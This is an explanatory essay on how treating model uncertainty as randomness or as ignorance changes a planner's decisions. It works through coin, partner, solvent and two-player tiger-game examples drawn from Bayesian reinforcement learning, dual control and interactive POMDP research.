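# Randomness or Ignorance: How a Planner's Treatment of Model Uncertainty Changes Its Decisions

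## Two kinds of uncertainty and the plans they lead to

Planning under uncertainty means choosing a course of action when its results are in doubt. Economists, control engineers and AI researchers express this doubt as probabilities, but a probability alone does not show the source of the doubt. A 50% chance that a supplier delivers on time may mean that this supplier is late about every other week. It may also mean that half of all suppliers are always punctual, the other half never are, and the buyer does not yet know which kind it has signed with. The forecast for the first delivery is 50% in both cases. The forecasts for the tenth delivery, given the first nine, can differ widely, and so can the buyer's plans, because the buyer can discover a supplier's fixed habit from its past deliveries.

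Aleatory uncertainty is what a planner treats as randomness that no further evidence available to it could remove. Epistemic uncertainty is about something fixed, or slowly changing, that evidence could reduce. The names mean roughly "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge", and the ideas are nearly as old as probability theory. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) find both in Pascal's work. He and Fermat tried to work out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, whose outcome can differ each time it is played. Shortly afterwards, Pascal framed belief in God as a wager on a fact that is either true or not. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) repeats a more everyday example, in which a weather forecaster can be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% and be very unsure of that figure for lack of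 data.

### Two coins

If a bettor knows that a coin is fair, the chance of heads stays 1/2 even after a run of twenty heads, because the bettor has already ruled out every explanation of the run except luck.

Now suppose a coin has an unknown bias θ, its long-run share of heads, and the bettor considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first forecast is again 1/2, by symmetry. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each possible bias by the probability of heads under that bias, then rescales the weights to sum to one. A bias of 0.8 now has four times the weight of a bias of 0.2, because it made heads four times as likely. The forecast for the second toss rises to 2/3.

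The two coins have the same forecast for a single toss but different forecasts for two. The chance of two heads in a row is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for the coin of unknown bias. The chance of two heads is the average of θ² if θ stays fixed, and the square of the average θ if a new θ is drawn before every toss. The difference is the variance of θ, here 1/12, so the two treatments agree about pairs of tosses only when the bettor is certain of θ.

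The difference affects how much a bettor should pay for information. Suppose the bettor can stake one unit at even odds on either face, and can pay to see one practice toss first. If the coin is fair, seeing the toss is worth nothing. If the coin's bias is unknown, the bettor can back whichever face came up and win with probability 2/3. That gains 1/3 of a unit on average, which is the most the bettor should pay to see the toss.

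Someone who has watched ten thousand tosses knows the coin's bias θ closely but still cannot predict the next toss. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of a detector with an unknown rate of false alarms. Experiments can determine the rate, but the timing of the next false alarm remains random. Most real problems combine both kinds of uncertainty in this way.

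### From forecasts to plans

Computer scientists usually model planning as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the planner sees a state s, picks an action a, receives a reward r, and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). A discount factor γ, at most 1, scales down later rewards. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the planner cannot see the whole state, so it keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over what it does not know, and uses Bayes' rule to update b from its observations.

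A planner that is unsure how its environment responds to its actions has several candidate models, each with a label θ and its own transition probabilities P_θ. When the uncertainty is about another agent, θ is that agent's type, meaning the fixed hidden characteristics, such as goals, beliefs and skill, that determine how it behaves. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats such unknown parameters as hidden states, so an MDP with unknown parameters becomes a POMDP even if the planner can observe everything else about the state.

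Averaging the candidates by their probability gives a single model, the averaged model:

P̄(s′|s,a) = Σ b(θ) P_θ(s′|s,a)

Its forecasts for the next step are exactly right, given the belief. What happens afterwards depends on how the planner looks ahead. Belief-space planning solves

V(s,b) = max_a Σ P̄(s′|s,a) [r + γV(s′,b′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states, V is the best total the planner can expect, and b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule will produce once s′ has come about. (Anything the planner learns from its reward counts as part of s′.) The averaged model P̄ uses the belief of the moment, so at the following step it uses b′. In the coin example this is the move from 1/2 to 2/3.

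Planning with noise replaces b′ with b, which freezes the belief. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012) give both equations in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* and point out that this is the only difference. They call the averaged model the mean MDP. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the belief-space equation with an integral over θ and uses the usual name for the enlarged problem, a Bayes-adaptive MDP.

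That small substitution can produce odd plans. Suppose a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. In the averaged model, each push opens it with probability 1/2, so pushing five times looks like an excellent plan, with a 97% chance of getting a robot through. The true chance is 50%, because the first push shows whether the door is locked and repeating it changes nothing. Sorg and colleagues make the general point that when every candidate world is deterministic, the effects of untried actions still look random to a planner that has averaged over the candidates, even though trying an action once in a given state permanently resolves the uncertainty about its effect there.

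### Four planners

Certainty equivalence means acting as if the best estimate of an unknown quantity were exactly right. In planning with noise, the planner keeps the whole spread of its belief but treats it as fresh randomness at every future step. In passive learning, the planner revises its belief between plans as evidence arrives, but makes each plan as if the belief will never change again. The mean-MDP agent of Sorg and colleagues works this way. In belief-space planning, the planner takes into account how each action will change its later belief. Only this approach can give it a reason to probe, which means choosing an action partly for what it will reveal. For example, a driver might edge forward to see whether another car yields.

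Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, compare several of these approaches on perhaps the simplest system that can tell them apart. A controller wants to bring a number x to zero. It applies a push u, and the next value is ax + bu plus some noise. The controller knows a. It does not know b, the strength of its own push, and its belief about b has mean μ and variance σ². Effort costs Uu². The certainty-equivalent push is

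u = −aμx / (U + μ²)

On the averaged model, looking one step ahead, the best push is

u = −aμx / (U + σ² + μ²)

The variance is now in the denominator. A hard push of unknown strength may overshoot, and the averaged model includes a penalty for that risk, so the controller pushes more gently.

A gentler push reveals less about b. Suppose a, μ, U, x and the noise variance are all 1, and σ² is 8. The certainty-equivalent controller pushes with force 0.5, and observing the result reduces its variance for b from 8 to about 2.7. The cautious controller pushes with force 0.1, and its variance only falls to 7.4. The certainty-equivalent controller learns more as a side effect of ignoring its uncertainty. As σ² grows, the cautious push shrinks towards zero and yields less information, until the controller neither acts nor learns, however far x has drifted. Control engineers call this the turn-off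 phenomenon.

A controller that looks only one step ahead cannot benefit from what it learns, so Klenske and Hennig extended the horizon to two steps and accounted for how the controller would update its belief between them. In their example, the expected cost was then lowest at two values of the first control input, one on either side of zero. A moderate push in either direction was better than none, because the controller could use what it learned from that push to choose the next one better.

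Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, published this idea in Russian in 1960 and in English translation a year later. He called it dual control, meaning control in which one action both steers a system and yields information about it. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) recounts Feldbaum's insight that a controller of an uncertain process must direct the state towards the goal and also perturb the process to learn what it is controlling. In principle, dynamic programming gives the optimal dual controller by working backwards from the last step. The belief-space equation above is this recursion.

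### A partner of unknown reliability

The planners differ more sharply in an example with round numbers. In each of N rounds, a person can join a venture with the same partner, who is either always reliable or always unreliable, with equal probability. Joining yields +1 if the partner is reliable and −1.2 if not. Staying out yields 0, and only joining reveals the partner's type. All rounds count equally.

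A round of joining is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.1 on the averaged model. In planning with noise, the belief is frozen, so this value never changes and the planner stays out forever, earning 0. In passive learning, the planner can update its belief, but its first-round plan is the same, and it observes nothing while it stays out. Its belief therefore never changes, and it also stays out forever and earns 0.

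A belief-space planner compares total payoffs over all the rounds. If it joins once and the partner turns out reliable, which has probability 0.5, it can keep joining and collect N in total. If the partner fails, it loses 1.2 and quits. The expected total is 0.5N − 0.6, which is already positive for two rounds, at 0.4, and reaches 4.4 for ten. With a single round it is −0.1, so every planner should stay out. This supports Hüllermeier and Waegeman's remark that the source of an agent's uncertainty may be irrelevant when it simply has to decide.

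With ten rounds ahead, the two planners disagree whenever the chance of a reliable partner is between about 11% and 55%. Passive learning joins only when a single round has a positive expected payoff, which requires a chance above 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. Below that, it never joins and so never learns about the partner. Belief-space planning counts the payoff from all ten rounds, so it joins whenever the chance exceeds 1.2/11.2, or about 11%. Below 11% neither planner joins, because the expected loss from testing the partner exceeds the expected gain. This follows the rule in the thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) that belief-space planning takes exploratory actions only if they improve the expected return over the horizon, given the prior.

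Certainty equivalence gives erratic results here because they depend on which estimate is taken as best. A planner that treats the more probable type as certain will join at 51% and stay out at 49%. At 51% it earns as much as belief-space planning, provided it drops the partner after a failure, even though its decision to join doesn't account for what it could learn.

Planning with noise gives the right answer to a different problem, in which the partner's reliability is drawn afresh every round. Joining would then lose 0.1 each time, so the best plan would be to stay out for ever. That problem has the same first-round forecast as the real one.

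### When the evidence comes anyway

Suppose the example is the same except that the partner's type becomes public after the first round, whatever anyone does. Passive learning still stays out in round one, then updates, and half the time joins for the remaining nine rounds, earning 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 on average. Belief-space planning does the same, because joining in the first round would still lose 0.1 on average and would reveal nothing the planner wouldn't learn anyway.

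| Planner, ten rounds | Only joining reveals the type | Type becomes public after round one |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with noise | 0 | 0 |
| Passive learning | 0 | 4.5 |
| Belief-space planning | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Type known from the start | 5 | 5 |

The bottom row is an upper bound, because no belief-space plan can be expected to beat a planner who knows the true model (Guez et al., 2012, *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*). The 0.6 shortfall in the first column is the expected loss from the test, which loses 1.2 half the time.

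When the type becomes public also matters. If that happens only after the second round, waiting is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4.0, and joining at once, worth 4.4, is again better. Probing is worthwhile when it reveals the type sooner than the planner would otherwise learn it, and the benefit of learning sooner exceeds the loss from probing.

In the 1970s, the control theorists Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse worked out a general condition under which probing has no benefit in linear systems with quadratic costs. In Corva's account, a control has a dual effect (of second order) if past control inputs influence the covariance of the estimation error, that is, how well the controller can know the state. Without this effect, certainty equivalence is optimal, meaning the controller may treat its estimate as the truth. Bar-Shalom and Tse also claimed the converse, that certainty equivalence can be optimal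 only without a dual effect. Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel later found a flaw in the proof of the converse and gave a counterexample. In their system, control affects the error covariance but certainty equivalence is still optimal, so probing may not be worthwhile even when the controller can learn from it.

Corva gives a small calculation that shows how a dual effect arises. An agent can stay where it is or move two units away. If its sensor is equally good everywhere, the next reading provides 0.55 nats of information (a nat is a unit like the bit) in either place, so the agent has no reason to choose between them for the information. If the sensor's noise grows with distance from the origin, the reading still provides 0.55 nats if the agent stays but only 0.17 if it moves, so the agent's actions now affect what it will know, even though its goals haven't changed.

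A recent result in control theory resembles the partner example. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives an explicit optimal policy for a class of linear systems with a single input and unknown parameters. Until there is enough data, the policy adds a randomised term to its control signal to excite the system. After that, it becomes a certainty-equivalent controller. Rantzer plans against the worst case instead of averaging over a prior, which is a different standard of optimality. But the reason for probing is the same, because a planner can't learn what an input does without using it, just as it can't learn about the partner by staying out.

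### Ten exposures

When a planner faces the same risk repeatedly, treating ignorance as noise can make it either too cautious or not cautious enough, even within one forecast. People often expect this treatment to make a planner cautious, as it did in the partner example.

Suppose that a new solvent has either a 1% or a 19% chance of doing harm each time it is used. The two rates are equally likely, and whichever is true applies to every use. The average rate is 10%, so the expected number of harms in the next ten uses is one, whether a planner treats its uncertainty about the rate as randomness or as ignorance. But the two treatments give very different probabilities of no harm and of several harms.

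With fresh draws, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With a fixed unknown rate, it is 1 − ½(0.99¹⁰ + 0.81¹⁰), or 49%, because half the time the solvent is nearly safe and ten uses will probably cause no harm. But five or more harms are about eight times as likely with a fixed rate (1.3%) as with fresh draws (0.16%), because a bad solvent is bad on every use.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, consider this effect the more important reason for structural engineers to distinguish the kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on one another, and an engineer who mislabels it may miss the dependence. For any spread of rates, the averaged model, which makes a fresh draw for each exposure, never understates the chance of at least one harm and never overstates the chance that every exposure does harm. For thresholds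 between one harm and all harms, it can err in either direction, depending on the numbers. The averaged model will therefore make a planner too cautious if one harm is a catastrophe, and not cautious enough if the planner can absorb four harms but not a fifth.

Planning with noise can also lead to too much risk. Suppose each use of the solvent adds 1 to the total reward and each harm subtracts 8. Under the averaged model, each use has an expected value of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so planning with noise continues through all ten uses, whatever happens, for an expected total of 2. But a harm on the first use raises the probability of the 19% rate from 50% to 95%, and at that rate each further use has an expected value of −0.52. Even if the first harm comes as late as the ninth use, the probability of the 19% rate is still 79%. The best plan is to stop at the first harm, which gives an expected total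 of 3.2.

Passive learning also finds that plan. It starts using the solvent because the first use looks profitable, and each use is also a test. It did not learn this way in the partner example because the action that looked best on the averaged model was the one that gave no information.

### How far the guarantee for belief-space planning goes

Belief-space planning earned at least as much as passive learning and planning with noise in all of these examples. Any planner's behaviour amounts to a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, and belief-space planning finds the rule with the highest expected total. Passive learning and planning with noise also follow such rules, so neither can do better in expectation if the prior is right and the computation is exact.

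Probing does better in expectation, but not in every case. Half the time the partner is unreliable, and then the planner that probes finishes at −1.2 while the planners that stayed out finish at 0.

The prior matters more. Suppose the planner believes in even odds but only 5% of partners are reliable. Joining once then earns 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1.2 = −0.64 on average, while a passive learner with the same mistaken belief stays out and earns 0. A prior can also leave out the truth. A partner who behaves well in the first round in order to cheat in the rest is neither of the two types in the example. After one success, the planner would conclude that the partner is permanently reliable. Its model would then give the first betrayal probability zero, and Bayes' rule does not define an update for such an event.

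Exact computation is also rare. The planner has to work out the best action for every combination of state and belief it might reach. Sorg and colleagues note that the set of possible beliefs is often infinite and that a planner that keeps learning may never hold the same belief twice. Even in Klenske and Hennig's example, with one unknown number and two steps, the expected cost has no closed form, so they estimated it by sampling. In *EUBRL*, Ma and Lee (2025) describe full belief-space planning as typically intractable. They consider the averaged model, re-solved as data come in, a simple and effective alternative.

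That alternative is passive learning. It has the weakness shown in the partner example, so researchers usually add something to compensate. Sorg and colleagues add a bonus to each action's reward, in proportion to the spread of the candidate models' predictions about that action. The bonus tends towards zero as the planner learns, however random the world is, so the planner does not keep testing a coin it already knows is fair. Ma and Lee object that adding a bonus to an unreliable reward estimate can mislead the planner. They instead shift weight from the estimated reward to the uncertainty while the planner knows little. Both methods account for some of the value of information without computing it from the planner's future decisions.

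### Whether the distinction is real

All of this assumes that someone can sort uncertainties into aleatory and epistemic, which engineers have debated for decades. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) defends a firm distinction in which aleatory uncertainty is a property of the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty belongs to the observer, and argues that blending them biases the analysis. The two are hard to separate even in the paper's own example of wind on a building. The wind varies naturally, but engineers know its statistics only from limited records, so any model of the randomness is itself uncertain.

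Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen instead call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller thinks they could reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. The label then depends on the model and on the person who built it. Earthquake specialists report the same from practice. The conference abstract *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses* describes the classification as not absolute, since it changes with how a model is parameterised.

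In machine learning, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) collect current definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* and show that some contradict each other. Suppose a learner has narrowed a coin down to two candidates, one that always lands heads and one that never does. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if that means how much the candidates disagree, but it has almost none if that means how many candidates are left. Kirchhof and colleagues also describe a chatbot whose uncertainty about the right answer is irreducible given the conversation so far, but reducible if it can ask the user a follow-up question. They also cite Mucsányi and colleagues, who tested twelve methods meant to estimate the two kinds separately. The paired estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so in practice both estimates measured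 much the same thing.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have been used for too many different quantities. They start from a decision and its associated loss, and measure uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from its best action. The reducible part is the amount by which future data is expected to lower this loss. "Reducible" therefore has a definite meaning, and the reducible part can be computed, only when the loss, the learning method and the policy for gathering data are all specified.

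These criticisms seriously weaken the idea that every uncertainty comes with a label anyone could read off, but they matter much less for planning. A planner already has the three missing items: a reward, a rule for updating its belief, and a set of actions to choose from. It needs to know only which uncertainty its own evidence could reduce. The spin and speed of a tossed coin may well determine how it lands, but a bettor without a high-speed camera can't use that fact and loses nothing by calling the toss random. A planner's model also resolves the chatbot's puzzle, because whether the chatbot's doubt is reducible depends on whether asking is one of its options, and the model lists those options.

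The partner example closely fits the definition of Bickford Smith and colleagues. All of the doubt about the partner is reducible under a policy of joining once, and none of it is under a policy of staying out. The loss also matters. If joining an unreliable partner yielded +0.5 instead of −1.2, joining would be right with either type, and the doubt would not affect any decision. Some risk analysts take the same practical view. A report by PNNL, a US national laboratory, cites the opinion that an ambiguous label does not matter if it leaves the insights for decision-makers unchanged, and sets out to test whether relabelling changes them.

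This reply still requires someone to decide which unknowns go into the model as types and which go in as noise, and a mistake there may never be discovered. The forum essay *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue* calls aleatoric uncertainty the kind "you've given yourself permission to stop thinking about", but grants that drawing such a line is sometimes correct engineering. In the partner example, a planner that treats the partner's unreliability as noise stays out, and while it stays out it never sees the run of successes or failures that would prove the label wrong.

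## The tiger game with a second player

The partner in the earlier example was either reliable or unreliable and stayed that way. Many agents also gather their own evidence and act on it, so to predict them a planner has to keep track of what they have probably seen. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) works out how a planner can do this and compares the result with a planner that treats the other agent as noise. The test case is a game small enough to check by hand.

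### The rules

A player faces two doors, one with a prize behind it and the other with a tiger. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger door gives a reward of −100. At each step the player can open the left door, open the right door, or listen, which gives a reward of −1. Listening produces a growl, which comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side with probability 0.15. When someone opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the game continues.

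With one step left, the only reason to listen is to avoid the risk of opening the tiger's door. If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the left door has an expected reward of 10(1 − p) − 100p. This is higher than the −1 for listening only if p is below 0.1.

This version of the game adds a second player with the same doors, actions and payoffs. Neither player's payoff depends directly on what the other does. But if either opens a door, the tiger moves, and everything both players have heard so far becomes useless. A player who listens also gets a hint about the other's move. If the other player opened a door, that door creaks with probability 0.9. If the other player listened, there is silence with probability 0.9 and a false creak from each door with probability 0.05. A player who opens a door learns nothing from the sounds of that step.

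### Putting the other player into the state

In an ordinary POMDP for this game, the hidden state is the tiger's location. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, adds a model of the other player to the state. The planner then holds a joint belief about where the tiger is and what the other player is like. It can't observe the other player's model or change it directly, but it can influence what the other player observes.

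Models of the other player are either intentional or subintentional. An intentional model assumes that the other player has beliefs and preferences and chooses rationally, so the planner predicts a move by solving the other player's decision problem. A subintentional model predicts moves without these assumptions. The simplest treats every action as equally likely. Another, called fictitious play, assumes that the other player draws its actions from fixed but unknown frequencies, which the planner learns by counting the player's past actions, much as the bettor learned the bias of a coin. A third is a finite-state controller, a small machine that moves between internal states as observations arrive and picks each action based on its current state.

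Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use an intentional model of the second player in the tiger game. They assume that the planner knows everything about this player except its belief about the tiger, so the only unknown is the probability the player assigns to the tiger being on the left. Unlike the partner's reliability, this probability changes during the game, but it changes by Bayes' rule, so the planner can track it approximately.

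Suppose the planner has no idea where the tiger is and knows that the second player has no idea either. The planner listens and hears a growl from the left but no creak. It updates its belief in two stages.

The first is prediction. The planner solves the second player's problem and finds that a player who puts 50% on "left" will certainly listen. The second player will then hear a growl, which will move its belief in "left" to 0.85 or 0.15, with 0.85 more likely if the tiger is on the left. The planner doesn't know which growl the second player heard, so it keeps all four combinations of the tiger's position and the second player's belief.

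Then comes correction. The planner weights each combination by the probability of what it heard itself, and rescales.

| Tiger | Second player's belief in "left" | After prediction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

The planner is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. It is also 74.5% sure that the second player thinks the tiger is more likely to be on the left, although it has heard nothing from that player. Both are listening to the same tiger, so evidence about the tiger is also evidence about what the other player believes.

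### The same player as noise

The rival planner assumes that at every step the second player opens the left door with probability 0.1, opens the right door with probability 0.1, and listens with probability 0.8. It has no other model of the second player. It still updates its belief about the tiger and plans its listening with later decisions in mind, so only its treatment of the second player differs.

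Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi chose those numbers to match the prediction of a modelling planner that knows nothing about the second player's belief and so considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. With one step left, the second player opens the left door if its belief in "left" is below 0.1 and the right door if it is above 0.9, so the modelling planner assigns a probability of 0.1 to each door being opened. The noise planner is thus using the averaged model of the previous section, and both planners start with the same one-step prediction. Their values with one step left are also equal, because the second player's move comes too late to affect the planner. Any difference over longer horizons must therefore come from how the planners carry that prediction forward.

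Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi identify two ways that treating the second player as noise hurts a planner. One is that old growls become less informative, since the tiger may have moved. A player alone in the game who starts at 50% and hears two growls from the left is 97% sure that the tiger is there, while the noise planner is only 95.3% sure. With a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door, this difference lowers the value of opening the right door from 6.7 to 4.8. Some of this loss comes from the game itself, because the second player does sometimes move the tiger, and the modelling planner also does worse than a player alone.

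The other drawback is that the noise planner can never revise its predictions about the second player, which stay at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 after any history.

### Two steps, then three

With two steps left, the modelling planner already has the higher value. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi attribute the gain to the planner's knowledge of how many steps the second player has left. Learning plays no part in it. A second player with another turn to come can wait, and the rules imply that with two steps left it opens a door only if it puts the chance of the tiger being behind that door below 4.5%, compared with 10% on the last step. The modelling planner therefore expects each door to open with probability 0.045, while the noise planner still assumes 0.1.

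A noise planner that used a noise rate of 0.045 for early steps and 0.1 for the last could make the same gain without tracking anyone's beliefs. So this part of the advantage comes from using a single noise rate that is right for only one step, and has little to do with the difference between randomness and ignorance.

Learning about the second player begins to matter with three steps left. Suppose the planner starts with no information about the second player's belief, listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. According to Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, it now predicts that the second player will open the left door with probability 0.009, listen with probability 0.966, and open the right door with probability 0.025. The noise planner still assigns these actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

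The modelling planner's predictions are probably overconfident. They appear to come from spreading the second player's updated belief evenly over its possible range, whereas Bayes' rule gives more weight to the confident end. A second player who started at least 86% sure that the tiger was on the left, but not sure enough to open a door, will open the right door after one more growl from the left. About a tenth of the players who listen at the first step are in that position. Recalculating with Bayes' rule gives probabilities of roughly 0.026 for opening the left door, 0.90 for listening and 0.076 for opening the right door. The modelling planner still predicts that the second player is about three times as likely to open the right door as the left, which the noise planner can't express.

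Each value curve in the paper shows the reward a planner expects under its own model, which may differ from the reward it would actually get. For example, when the tiger is on the left with probability 0.1 and two steps remain, both planners listen, then open the left door if the growl comes from the right and otherwise listen again. They would get the same reward, yet the noise planner values its position at 3.0 and the modelling planner at 4.1, because the noise planner overestimates how often the tiger moves. This overestimate reduces the noise planner's actual reward only when it leads to a different plan.

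### Haste from noise

In the paper's policy graphs, which give the best first action for every starting belief, the noise planner is less cautious than the modelling planner, although it was more cautious with the unreliable partner. With three steps left, the noise planner opens a door at once if the probability that the tiger is behind it is below 0.045, while the modelling planner does so only below 0.029. By the same arithmetic, a player alone in the game would wait until the probability was below about 0.003.

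The noise planner opens the door sooner because it expects its information to go out of date. Suppose the tiger is behind the left door with probability 0.04. If the noise planner listens for another step, it expects that probability to rise to 0.13 before it takes the new growl into account, because someone may have moved the tiger. The modelling planner expects a rise to only 0.08, so it listens again before opening. The loss from opening too soon is easiest to calculate with two steps left, where the two planners also disagree at this probability. Opening at once is worth 4.6, and listening first is worth 5.4.

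The safe action in the partner example, staying out of the venture, taught the planner nothing. In the tiger game, the safe action is listening, which is how the player learns, and noise makes what it learns less useful.

Very little of this haste seems to come from failing to learn about the second player. If the noise planner used 0.045 for each door instead of 0.1, its cutoff would fall to about 0.027, close to the modelling planner's. The noise planner is hasty mainly because it assumes that the second player is as impatient at the start as at the end.

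### What a creak is worth

The modelling planner gets different information from the creaks. Before the first step, it assigns a probability of 0.09 to the second player opening a door. A creak raises this to about 0.48. If the second player did open a door, the tiger has moved, so the planner's earlier evidence about its location no longer applies. The second player also no longer knows where the tiger is, so it will listen for a while without moving the tiger again, which makes growls from then on more reliable than usual.

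This can reverse a fairly strong opinion. Suppose the planner starts 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, then hears two growls from the right. If it heard no creak either time, it still gives "left" a probability of 0.15, which is too high to open the left door on the last step. If it heard a creak with the first growl and no creak with the second, the probability falls to 0.06 and the planner opens the left door. The first growl counts in full because it comes from the tiger's new position.

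The noise planner's policy depends only on the growls, so the planner arrives at 0.11 and listens whether it hears silence or a creak. Listening is correct only after silence.

The planner hears creaks during the listening it would do anyway to locate the tiger. In the terms of the previous section, it probes for the tiger and learns about the second player as a by-product. The game therefore shows the value of keeping a belief about another agent, but it is a weak test of whether a planner should give up reward to find out what another agent is like.

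### Beliefs about beliefs

So far the second player has thought about the tiger but not about the planner. A more realistic second player would also have a model of the planner, which might include the planner's model of the second player, and so on without end. A planner can't compute with infinitely many nested beliefs, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut off the nesting at a finite level. A level-0 player treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 player models others as level-0 players, a level-2 player models them as level 1 or lower, and so on.

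The planner in the tiger example is at level 1, so it models the second player as a noise planner. The framework still treats others as noise, but only at the lowest level, where the planner uses this assumption to predict someone else.

A planner that considers M models at each level must solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs to solve a level-l problem, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. Even ordinary POMDPs are PSPACE-hard with a finite horizon, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. With an infinite horizon they are undecidable, so no algorithm can solve all of them.

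The candidate models also multiply during play, because each one splits according to what the other player might have observed. *Iterative Online Planning in Multiagent Settings with Limited Model Spaces* (Chen, Doshi and Zeng, 2015) gives a tiger example in which two candidates become four after one step. In general, the number grows exponentially with time.

More levels don't guarantee good predictions either. A planner that stops at some level can misjudge an opponent who reasons more deeply, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi explain that no planner can avoid this completely. To be optimal, it would have to model the other player's model of itself, which leads to a self-reference problem like the one in Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A low level may be enough for human opponents. Ng, Boakye and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes-Adaptive Interactive POMDPs*, cite evidence that most people use no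 more than two levels of reasoning in strategic games, and suggest that limit for modelling people.

### Where the models come from

The tiger example also assumes that the planner knows the second player's payoffs, hearing and time horizon, and knows that the second player is rational. In practice, the planner would need a prior over all of these. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi leave the choice of prior as an open question, but suggest that it could be based on Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces a given behaviour. They also note that the planner's beliefs can be expected to converge only if the prior satisfies absolute continuity, which roughly means that it doesn't give zero probability to anything that could really happen.

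Researchers often pick a small set of models by hand, and Chen and colleagues point out that the set may not include the true one. Their algorithm starts with a few models, plays repeatedly against the other agent, and replaces the least probable model with one that better fits the observed behaviour. In tests on two problems with up to five agents, the set almost always came to include the true model or one the planner could not tell apart from it by observation. The method assumes that the other agent's behaviour stays fixed across many games, so it would work poorly against an opponent that was also adapting.

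Ng and colleagues let the players learn how reliable their hearing is while they play the two-player tiger game. Players who learned earned more than players who started with the same wrong values and could not learn, but less than players who had the right values from the start. More surprisingly, a learner that assumed its opponent was also learning earned less than one that correctly assumed the opponent already knew the probabilities. Ng and colleagues suggest that the learner expected a hesitant opponent and so spent more time listening. The experiments were small, with one level of nesting and plans only two steps long.

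Han and Gmytrasiewicz (2018), in *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs*, went further and tried to learn almost everything about the second player at once: its initial belief, its hearing, its payoffs, and its assumptions about how the tiger moves. These involve eight unknown numbers, which they estimated with 2,000 weighted guesses, updated over 50 steps. In the main experiment, the second player waited for three growls in a row from one side and then opened the other door. The average estimates were very close to the true values. For example, the estimated penalty for meeting the tiger was 99.23, compared with a true penalty of 100.

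That accuracy is puzzling, because halving all of the second player's payoffs wouldn't change how a rational player behaves, so its behaviour can't reveal their scale. Something other than the evidence, perhaps the way the algorithm generates its guesses, must have helped determine the estimated scale. Predicting behaviour is an easier test, because a model only has to produce the right moves. On this test, the intentional model made fewer errors than fictitious play, which did better than assuming that all actions were equally likely. These comparisons measured only prediction errors, and fewer errors need not mean higher earnings.

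Later that year, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Han and Gmytrasiewicz presented a version that also learns how many levels deep the other player reasons. A NeurIPS reviewer found the results "rather inconclusive" and noted the lack of standard baselines.

A planner can also learn to predict the second player without attributing any goals to it. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2016), in *Bayesian Learning of Other Agents' Finite Controllers for Interactive POMDPs*, model the second player as a finite-state controller and use a prior that sets no upper limit on the number of internal states, so the model can grow with the evidence. They consider it worth modeling the other agent separately only if the planner knows that the agent is there, how the world responds to the two agents' joint actions, and what its own rewards are. Otherwise, they think it better to treat the other agent's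 effects as noise in the environment and learn how the environment behaves as a whole.

### Starting with noise on purpose

Modelling the second player takes more computation than treating it as noise, so a planner could model it only when that helps. In *Bimodal Switching for Online Planning in Multiagent Settings*, Sonu and Doshi (2013) propose a planner that starts by treating the second player as noise and models it later. Their method is for games without creaks, where the planner can infer the second player's moves only from their effect on the world. If the planner doesn't know where the tiger is, a growl from the right tells it almost nothing about the second player. But if it was already nearly certain that the tiger was on the left, the same growl suggests that the second player has just opened a door. So the planner first works out where the tiger is, then starts to model the second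 player.

The planner computes a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate of its value, and switches to modelling when the gap between them is small enough. The pessimistic estimate is the noise planner's value. Sonu (2015), in *Scalable Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Multiagent Systems*, gives a proof that this value never exceeds the modelling planner's.

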